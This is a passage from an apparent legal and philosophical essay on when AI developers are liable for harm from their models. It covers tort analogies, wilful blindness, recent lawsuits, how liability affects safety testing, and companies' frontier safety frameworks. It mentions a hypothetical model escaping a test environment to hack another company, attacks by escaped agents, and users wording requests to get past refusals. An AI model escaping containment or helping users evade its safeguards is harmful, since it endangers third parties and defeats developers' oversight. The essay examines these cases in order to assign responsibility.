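The comparison with Sue's rock isn't exact. A customer who wants to attack a hospital but doesn't know how is not much like a cart that is already rolling. But the difficulty of hacking has protected hospitals from most people who might want to attack them, and a model that makes hacking easy removes some of that protection. The larger difference is that Sue can see Bill at the bottom of the hill, while the developer knows only that some customer may attack somebody at some point. This would weaken the case against the developer if the chance of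 an attack were small.

Many philosophers also disagree with Barry and Øverland. Philippa Foot classed removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, and Samuel Rickless agrees. Jeff McMahan thinks whether it does or allows harm depends on who provided the barrier, whether it needs continuing effort and whether it was already working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a firefighter who moves his own safety net to catch five people instead of one merely allows the one to die. A developer that switches off its monitoring also withdraws a protection it provided and had to keep running, so on McMahan's test it would seem only to allow the attacks that follow.

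That seems too lenient, because the firefighter did not start the fire, whereas the developer trained the model that its monitoring was there to contain. The developer is closer to the woman with the teapot, who has to give a warning because she put the poison there. Considering only the moment when the developer removed the safeguard would be misleading, because the developer also created the need for it.

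Other people may also have relied on the safeguard. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because in some cases people reasonably believed that an obstacle to harm would stay in place. Suppose a hospital postponed an expensive security upgrade because a developer had announced that its model would refuse to help attackers. If the developer later relaxed the refusals without telling anyone, the hospital would have a stronger complaint than if it had never known about the refusals.

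It also matters who owns the barrier. Woollard imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Victor's car is in its path and would stop it, but Bob drives the car away. She thinks Bob does harm, rather than merely enabling it, because he removed something of Victor's that was protecting him. Someone who uses a model to disable a hospital's firewall is in Bob's position. In version B, the developer's model got past the other company's defences, and it is hard to say whether the model's actions count as the developer's own.

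Warren Quinn imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that the passenger kills the person, because he lets the train run for his own purpose. Similarly, a developer that notices its model leaving the test environment, and lets it continue because the results are interesting, seems to do any resulting harm itself. The case is less clear if nobody noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent argument that applying the distinction between doing and allowing harm to people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

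### Where the tiger comparison holds

In some respects a developer is more responsible than a tiger's keeper. The developer chose the data and rewards that gave its model its abilities, while the keeper did not make tigers dangerous. A developer that hosts its model can also change the model's behavior, which a keeper cannot reliably do with a tiger.

The developer also has a greater advantage in knowledge than the tiger's keeper. Everyone knows that tigers are dangerous, and a neighbour who sees a rotten fence can complain to the council. A hospital cannot see most of a developer's test results or judge whether the monitoring works. It may not even know which models its attackers are likely to use. So the people at risk are less able to protect themselves from the model than from the tiger.

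The comparison fits best when an AI misbehaves autonomously. The model that broke out of a test in version B was not following anyone's instructions, just as a tiger that escapes and mauls someone is not. In both cases there is no criminal to blame, and the person who chose to keep something dangerous is the obvious candidate to pay for the damage.

### Where it breaks down

A tiger attacks without anyone directing it, whereas in most cases of misuse a person chooses the victim and the model supplies the skill. The tiger comparison leaves out that person's choice.

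Misuse also exposes a difference between an ability and a tendency. Every dog can bite, but liability under the scienter rule depends on whether the owner knew that this one was inclined to. A capability test shows only what a model can do when someone asks it to, so a test of its propensity to misbehave is closer to a record of bites. Yet a model with no harmful tendencies might still be extremely dangerous if someone misuses it. A developer that offers a powerful model to millions of strangers can safely assume that a few of them want to attack someone, and Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated people who hijack a system as a foreseeable danger. But the developer's knowledge is then about the public as well as the model.

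Even a model's abilities are less certain than a tiger's. People have learned what tigers are like over thousands of years, and one tiger is much like another. Developers have to examine each new model separately, shortly before they release it, and testers may disagree about what the results mean. A developer might therefore honestly misjudge a new model, while a keeper who claimed not to know that his tiger was dangerous would be lying or very foolish.

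The comparison is weaker still for open weights. An escaped tiger is a single animal that the authorities can recapture or shoot, but nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights. Releasing them is therefore more serious than anything a tiger's keeper normally does. Whoever releases them also soon loses control, which was one of the premises in favour of a duty.

A tiger in a back garden is of little use to anyone except its owner, so the public loses almost nothing if he gives it up, but millions of people may use an AI model for their work, including the security teams that protect hospitals. A zoo is a closer comparison, and some US courts have required injured visitors to prove that a zoo was negligent. However, a zoo's visitors chose to come and see the animals. The patients in version A may not have benefited from the model, and if so, it is hard to see why they in particular should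 bear the harm from something that benefits everyone else.

Finally, the usual version of the comparison includes a well-built cage. Zookeepers know roughly how strong a fence must be because they have kept tigers for a long time, but nobody has comparable experience of containing a model that can break into networks. This could count in the developer's favour, since it is hardly careless not to use a cage that doesn't exist. One could also argue that a person without a proven cage should not get a tiger. The first argument fits a developer that has discovered a modest danger in a model people already depend on. The second is more convincing when the danger is severe and the model is unreleased.

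### A thief who lets the tiger out

Someone who wants to keep the comparison could add a deliberate wrongdoer to it. Suppose a thief cuts the lock on a tiger's cage and the tiger kills a neighbour. The law is divided on whether the keeper is liable. This version is a good match for cases where an outsider steals a model's weights and uses them for an attack. The developer, like the keeper, tried to keep the thief out, and the dispute would be mostly about how good the security was.

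The tiger comparison fits version A less well. The developer sold the attacker access and ran the model each time he sent a request. The attacker only had to phrase his requests so that the model did not refuse them, whereas a thief would have to cut a lock. A closer comparison is a business that hires out trained guard dogs to the public. The dogs should ignore any command to attack an innocent person, but the owner knows that some customers have found words that make them obey. If one of those customers sets a dog on somebody, calling the customer a thief would be a weak defence for the owner.

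In the guard-dog example, the customer chooses the victim, whereas a thief can't control where a loose tiger goes and may well be attacked himself. Adding a thief to the tiger example makes it a better illustration of an intervening crime, but it still omits much of what makes AI misuse worrying, which is that a dangerous system will follow the misuser's instructions.

### Dogs, dynamite, guns and employees

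A dog that has bitten someone is the best comparison for the effect of a test result. Its owner had no particular reason to worry before the bite, and now he does. As with a new model, his reason to worry is what he has learned about this individual, not its species. But the comparison suggests that the developer must wait for something like a bite, when the purpose of testing is to find dangers before they hurt anyone. It also understates the danger, because a dog bites one person at a time, while thousands of customers can use the same model at once.

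Dynamite is useful in a way that a back-garden tiger isn't, because builders need to blast rock. They also know the danger when they start, which is why Fletcher thinks that blasters seldom have an excuse. But he mentions a Utah case in which blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The farmer lost the case because nobody could have expected this. An AI developer could make the same argument about a bizarre accident, but not about the kind of attack its own testers had carried out.

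*Just Strict Liability* gives a different reason for treating dynamite and AI alike. The article argues that people wrong others when they hand a task that affects them to something that cannot notice them and adapt to them as a person would. Explosives cannot do this, and the article holds that algorithms cannot either. It would apply strict liability when AI replaces human control, as in a driverless car, and negligence when AI assists someone who remains in control. On that basis, the developer in version B should pay even if it was careful, because it left an agent to act by itself. Negligence would apply in version A, where the attacker was directing the model himself. But the comparison with dynamite understates what AI systems can notice. A model can sometimes recognise that it is attacking a hospital and refuse to go on, and developers train models to do that.

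Comparing AI to a gun includes the human wrongdoer, whom the tiger comparison leaves out, but it obscures how much control the developer of a hosted model keeps. Weil objects that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that would separate good uses from bad ones. This objection is fair for some abilities, since a model can help with chemistry homework and still refuse to design a nerve agent. It is less convincing for finding software flaws, because the developer often cannot tell whether an attacker or a defender is asking.

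Employees are perhaps the most natural comparison for AI agents, because they have some judgement, pursue goals that others give them and do useful work. An employer usually has to pay if an employee wrongfully injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised carefully. As Honoré explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is another case of bearing the risk that someone else may cause harm. The advantage of this comparison is that it treats an activity as normal and valuable while still making the business pay for the harm that comes with it.

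But an employee can lose his job or go to prison, and the victim can often sue him as well as the company. Nobody can sue a model, because modern law holds only people and organisations responsible. It is also not always clear whose employee the model would be. In version B it plainly works for the developer. In version A it is more like an agency worker whom the developer sends to a customer and who then helps the customer commit a crime. An employer might reasonably say that this was not part of the job.

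### What animal comparisons leave out

Choi objects to comparing AI with wild animals or children. He thinks these comparisons, like rules based on a model's technical features, draw attention away from the people who design, train and test AI systems, and let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Unlike a tiger's nature, which its keeper has to accept, a model's abilities result from people's decisions, often made under pressure to release the model before a competitor releases a rival one.

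Part of this objection seems unfair to the law on tigers, which makes the keeper pay and does not blame the tiger. Weil uses the comparison because he wants companies to think harder about whether to train and release dangerous models. But Choi is right that it encourages people to think mainly about containment. If an engineer warned that a particular kind of training was making a model better at attacking networks, and a manager told her to continue, the patients' lawyers would want to know. Because no one trained the tiger to bite, the comparison would not lead them to ask.

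## What counts as knowing, and whether the duty discourages testing

An engineer's warning would help the patients by showing what the company knew before the attack. But if knowledge makes a company liable, the company has a reason to avoid finding out.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A developer has actual knowledge of a danger if its staff are aware of it, usually because they have seen test results. It has constructive knowledge if the law treats it as knowing because it had reason to know or should have found out. It is wilfully blind if it strongly suspects the danger and makes sure that nobody confirms it.

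The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he didn't find SEB's patent. The Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids learning it, and that a jury could find that Pentalpha had done this. Someone who merely ignores a substantial risk is reckless, and someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent.

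A developer would be wilfully blind if its last model could break into networks, its next one was better at programming, and its managers cancelled the hacking tests to avoid having a record of the results. The term would not cover a start-up that, through carelessness, never thought about hacking.

How much the developer must know depends on the claim. In an ordinary negligence case, it is enough that the developer should have known. Aiding and abetting requires more than carelessness, and punitive damages usually do too. Many legal rules use the phrase "reason to know", which is narrower than "should know". Under section 12 of the second Restatement of Torts, a person has reason to know something if a sensible person would infer it from the information he already has. He should know it if reasonable care would have led him to find out, so only this second standard can require him to investigate.

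This could matter for the AI Agent Accountability Act, the Senate bill that would punish a developer that "knew or had reason to know" its agent could hack. If courts read those words as the Restatement does, a developer that never tested its agent might escape punishment, unless it already had reason to worry because of its earlier models.

It can also be hard to say what a company knows. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew, though other courts have been wary of this. AI developers raise a newer problem, because much of their monitoring is automatic. If software flags a conversation and no employee opens it, the company may have no actual knowledge of what it contains. A victim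 could reply that the company built the software to notice such things on its behalf, so the company at least had reason to know.

### Knowing what a model can do and what a user intends

In version A of the hospital example, the developer knows that its model can break into networks but knows nothing about the customer who will attack the hospital. Its knowledge of the model is a reason to install filters or delay the release. It would need to know something about the customer before it could suspend his account or call the police.

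The leading American case on warning about a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

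The *Tarasoff* duty depends on the therapist's special relationship with the patient, and judges have kept it narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unidentified child in his neighbourhood. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence.

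The Florida decision could matter in the suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). She alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman tactical advice, and that his conversations "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an imminent attack. In a suit filed in August, Reese Gourley, a survivor, accuses OpenAI of failing to escalate the conversations or suspend the user, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

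OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Some of the victims have since amended their complaints, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

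The victims might do better not to rely on *Tarasoff*. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a company whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to other people owes them a duty of care. The victims could argue that OpenAI created a risk by offering the public a model that would help plan a shooting, rather than merely learning of someone else's plan.

Joshi's phrase "any thinking human" also presumes that a human was reading. A therapist listens to every patient, but no company can have its staff read the conversations of hundreds of millions of users. Software can flag suspicious conversations, but it would make many mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 million people use a model and 500 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people.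 Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users would be dangerous.

Nobody would want the developer to report all of them to the police. It could have staff read the most alarming conversations and suspend some accounts, since a mistaken suspension does much less harm than a mistaken police visit. A duty of reasonable care could require stronger evidence for more drastic steps.

A developer has less excuse once it has flagged a particular user. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of a person later accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not alert the police. OpenAI has since agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement.

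In a California case, the two sides disagree about when OpenAI learned of the problem. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who she says stalked her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked in April 2026 and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. Doe's lawyer says OpenAI had refused to act for months, while OpenAI says it suspended the account the day it first heard about the situation. The logs may help show who is right.

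In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had altered real photos of her into sexual images at other users' request. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and that xAI did not take them down. If that is true, the company no longer had to predict this misuse, because it knew the misuse had happened and who the victim was.

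Ashley St. Clair's claims against xAI include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026), but so far the judges have mostly dealt with where the dispute should be heard. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms don't apply because her claim is about images other people made, not her own use of the platform. Clough's *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026) reports that a Texas judge refused in October to dismiss xAI's suit. Many victims of AI misuse will also be users of the same service, so they may face similar arguments, though a hospital with no account would not.

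### Lawsuits about what developers knew

Other suits accuse developers of knowing that a whole product was dangerous, not just that one user was. No court has decided, based on evidence, what the developer knew in any of those described here.

The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her son, who had begun using the company's chatbots shortly after he turned 14. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that the company, its founders and Google had to face negligence, product liability and wrongful death claims. Conway dismissed the claim that they had intentionally caused emotional distress.

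Conway held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care and described the complaint as "replete with allegations" that the defendants were aware of the risks, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway therefore decided that the companies would have owed a duty if they knew what Garcia said they knew, but she did not decide whether they knew it. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

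Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the ruling that existing law can deal with harm from AI without new doctrines, but *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs "false hope". The ruling is also a limited guide to version A, because Garcia's son was the user and no criminal came between the company and the harm.

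In their *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI executives knew the model's emotional features would endanger vulnerable users without guardrails. They also say OpenAI knew about their son's decline, which they describe as something "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped". If OpenAI does not dispute that its software recorded the warning signs, the court may have to decide whether a company knows something that only its software recorded.

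The parents also rely on changes to OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT. They claim that five days before the company launched the model GPT-4o in May 2024, it replaced a rule to refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to continue the conversation. They say it then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content the following February. These changes could be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, because a company that rewrites a safety rule has presumably thought about the risk it addresses. But OpenAI may have had good reasons for them. For example, it may have believed that an abrupt refusal leaves a distressed person feeling worse.

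In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate the case with others against OpenAI, twelve in all, and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Questions still open in May included whether a chatbot is a product or a service and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). The companies could win on one of those points without a judge or jury deciding what they knew.

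Florida's suit comes closer to the hospital example, because it concerns help with crimes. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* reports an allegation that OpenAI's internal documents had contained warnings since at least 2023 that its model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled the safety staff. If Florida proves this, OpenAI could hardly argue that criminal use was unforeseeable, though it could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

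OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That month Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He cited Altman's calls for the industry to slow down and the company's disclosures about the hacking of Hugging Face. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

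On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. They allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Their evidence includes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

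These remarks show that the companies' leaders take the risk seriously, but the remarks are much vaguer than a test result. Altman made his before OpenAI had released any of the models in the case. A court would find it easier to act on a report that a particular model had broken into a test network, because the court could ask what the developer did next. The complaint also describes specific incidents, including the attacks by escaped agents in 2026, which are better evidence for an order aimed at particular systems.

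The nonprofits must also show that they themselves were injured. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument under the same law in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). That argument might give the nonprofits standing to sue, but it would not show that a judge should halt an industry.

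### Whether liability discourages testing

Lawyers who sue AI companies now cite the companies' own warnings against them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect company lawyers to try to tone it down.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem extends to testing. A company that tests thoroughly can use its records to show that it was careful. But the same records may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that it knew could lead to punitive damages. He accepts that much of the pressure against testing comes from the market, since bad results put off customers. He is more worried about AI than about other dangerous products because regulators often force the makers of those other products to test and disclose.

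An example with invented figures shows when a selfish developer would skip a test. There is a 20 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, and the developer does nothing, misuse will cause $50 million of harm on average. A test costs $1 million. If the test finds the capability, the developer can spend another $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the harm to $10 million. For society as a whole, testing is worthwhile. Without the test, the expected harm is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. With the test, the total expected cost, including harm, is $1 million + 0.2 × ($2 million + $10 million), or $3.4 million.

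Whether the duty discourages a developer from testing depends on how juries treat the test records. Suppose victims of an untested model can prove enough to recover 30 percent of their losses on average. If the developer tested the model, a jury might see the records as proof that it knew the danger and released the model anyway. Victims might then recover 60 percent, doubled by punitive damages. Or the jury might see the records as proof of care, and victims might recover only 20 percent.

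| What the developer does | How the court responds | Expected cost of test and safeguard | Expected payments to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | Does not ask why | $0 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Skips the test | Treats this as careless, so victims recover 50 percent | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Tests | Holds the records against it | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | $3.8 million |
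| Tests | Accepts the records as proof of care | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | $1.8 million |

Ramakrishnan's worry is justified if courts hold test records against developers but do not ask why other developers have none. Skipping the test then saves the developer $800,000 but costs society as a whole $6.6 million. If courts treat the missing test as careless, testing is cheaper for the developer than skipping the test, even with a hostile jury. Some lawyers also expect good records to help. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) advises companies to keep thorough records of safety reviews and test attacks on their own models, to use in their defence.

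He also thinks strict liability would make the problem worse, because a developer would lose as soon as the evidence showed that its model caused the harm. This is less convincing, because a strictly liable developer pays whether or not it looked, so it gains more from finding a danger it can reduce. If victims in the example recovered 60 percent in either case, skipping the test would cost the developer $6 million, and testing would cost at most $3.8 million. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest where only the developer's tests could prove what caused an injury, as sometimes happens with chemicals, and weaker for hacking, where investigators can often get the evidence from the victim's computers or the model's logs.

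### Developers that do not look

Under negligence law, a developer that avoids testing can still be liable for dangers it should have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestos disease sued the manufacturers of the materials he had used. A federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of an expert and said that a manufacturer has a duty to test its product, so they could not use their failure to test as a defense.

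The victim would still have to show what a reasonable test would have found. This may be easier for AI than for most products, because if the developer has kept the weights, an expert can run exactly the same model years later. The expert would have to use only the testing methods available before the release, because better methods might reveal abilities that even a careful developer could not have found.

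Liability for constructive knowledge still deters developers less than liability for actual knowledge. A developer that should have known of a danger usually owes compensation but not punitive damages, so ignorance can remain cheaper. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces this advantage, but only if the victim can prove that managers suspected the danger and avoided confirming it. The standard of reasonable testing could also fall if every developer tested less, though courts can find a whole industry careless.

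Moral philosophers have a similar difficulty with people who are to blame for their own ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read a study in the latest issue of his medical journal that showed the danger. Smith separates his failure to read the journal, which she calls the benighting act, from the treatment, which he gave with good intentions. It is easy to blame him for not reading the journal, but harder to explain why he deserves extra blame for the blindness, when another doctor who also ignored it might, by luck, not have had such a patient.

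If a developer skips a hacking test and someone then uses its model to attack a hospital, the developer is like the doctor. It may be worse, since the doctor gained nothing from his ignorance, while a company may avoid a test because ignorance is useful in court. Tort law makes the developer pay only if there is an attack, so an equally careless but luckier developer pays nothing. Anyone who thinks the wrong lies in the decision not to test therefore has a reason to want a rule that applies directly to that decision, such as a legal duty to test.

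### Evidence from other industries

Evidence from the chemical industry gives some support to Ramakrishnan. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law rewards manufacturers for not doing research, because victims must prove that a chemical caused their illness and often cannot afford the studies. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found no publicly available results from basic toxicity tests for 43 percent, and a full set of results for only 7 percent. But tests also cost money, and US law did not generally require them for chemicals already on the market, so the figures do not show how much of the gap was due to fear of lawsuits.

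There is better evidence that companies keep quiet about what they already know. In 1991 the agency offered chemical companies limited fines if they handed over information about serious risks that the law had already required them to report, and the companies sent in more than 10,000 studies and reports. General Motors took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the delay for the company's board, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Training had also discouraged staff from writing words such as "defect".

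There is contrary evidence from hospitals. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. They compared one health system before and after the change, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline. But it did not produce the surge in lawsuits that many hospital lawyers would have predicted.

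AI developers have stronger commercial reasons to test than chemical companies do. A model that can find flaws in software is valuable to programmers, so its developer wants to know how good it is and tell customers. Fear of lawsuits is therefore unlikely to stop developers from testing for hacking ability. It is more likely to affect tests that bring in no customers, such as attempts to get past the developer's own safeguards or to see whether a model misbehaves when nobody is watching.

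Developers also cannot simply stop talking about danger. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it hides them. The nonprofits took one of their strongest quotations from this kind of disclosure to investors.

### Protecting and requiring tests

The obvious remedy is to require developers to test, as EU law already does for the most powerful models. A developer under that requirement gains no legal advantage by choosing not to test. But testers who give a model poor tools and little time can honestly report that it failed to break into anything, so the law also needs some check on how hard they tried.

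Legislators could also protect the results, as the United States does in aviation and medicine. Since 1976 pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually does not fine them or suspend their licences. Federal law also bars people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on it as evidence. In medicine, a 2005 law protects information that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations, but leaves patients' medical records available to their lawyers.

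Such protection would deprive victims of evidence. If the law had made all of OpenAI's internal safety work secret, Florida could not use the documents that it says prove its case. AI victims would probably lose more than crash victims do, because crash investigators publish the facts and other people can examine the wreckage. A narrower rule could let victims use test results to prove what the developer knew, but rule out punitive damages if the developer promptly reported the results and acted on them. In the example above, that would cut the cost of testing for a developer facing a hostile jury from $3.8 million to $2.6 million, which is less than the $3 million cost of skipping the test. The developer would have a reason to test, and would still pay compensation if its response was careless.

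Researchers outside the companies need a different kind of protection. Someone who tries to get past a model's safeguards may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and could lose their account or face legal threats. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to punish researchers who do this in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Developers would then find it harder to remain ignorant of flaws, because others would be looking too, and harder to deny knowing about a flaw once a researcher had reported it.

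In September 2026 Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see tests that a company would not normally publish, and notice if managers cancelled one. Managers would take a risk if they avoided a test to stay ignorant after an outsider had requested it in writing. The evaluators could also become witnesses in a lawsuit, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit what the evaluators see.

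Both promises are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its promise or narrow the evaluators' access when a model gives worrying results. Much would depend on whether the evaluators may choose their own tests and tell the authorities about a danger without the company's permission. If they need permission, the company might learn more about a danger without the people at risk finding out.

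## What developers promise to do about known dangers, and whether their safeguards have held

Developers had already made other voluntary promises before they promised to admit outside evaluators. Since 2023, leading AI companies have published frameworks that describe what they will do if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. These frameworks could be useful evidence in a lawsuit, because each one records what a developer considered careful before anything went wrong. Whether the safeguards work matters even more, because the law can require effective safeguards only if somebody knows how to build them.

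### How a test result leads to a safeguard

The basic idea is what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. If a model passes a certain level of ability (a capability threshold), such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, OpenAI also promises safeguards during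 development, and says it will halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run tests meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities before the first release of a new frontier model. If the results reach an alert threshold, they assess how close the model is to a critical capability level, at which it could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. If the model has reached that level, they choose safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. They must also write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed release. An internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

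Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four thresholds. One covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers help with new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important work and systems that could automate research, especially AI research. None is specifically about hacking, although Anthropic has announced that one of its models found thousands of serious software flaws.

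| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for hacking | No | Yes | Yes, at two levels |
| Before releasing a model that has passed a misuse threshold | Maintain at least its current protections against help with weapons | Write a safety case and find the residual risk acceptable | Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| When it promises to stop development | In some situations that depend on its competitors | No general promise, but the weights must be secure enough | At the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
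| Allowance for competitors | Its promises to delay depend on them | Considers what other public models can do | May adjust its requirements |

All three companies are mainly trying to prevent very large disasters. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In version A of the hospital example, a customer gets around a model's refusals and attacks one hospital. The harm from that attack would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still omit a reasonable safeguard against the attack.

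The companies also decide for themselves whether they have kept their promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it does not state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, praises several recent improvements but criticizes Google DeepMind for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

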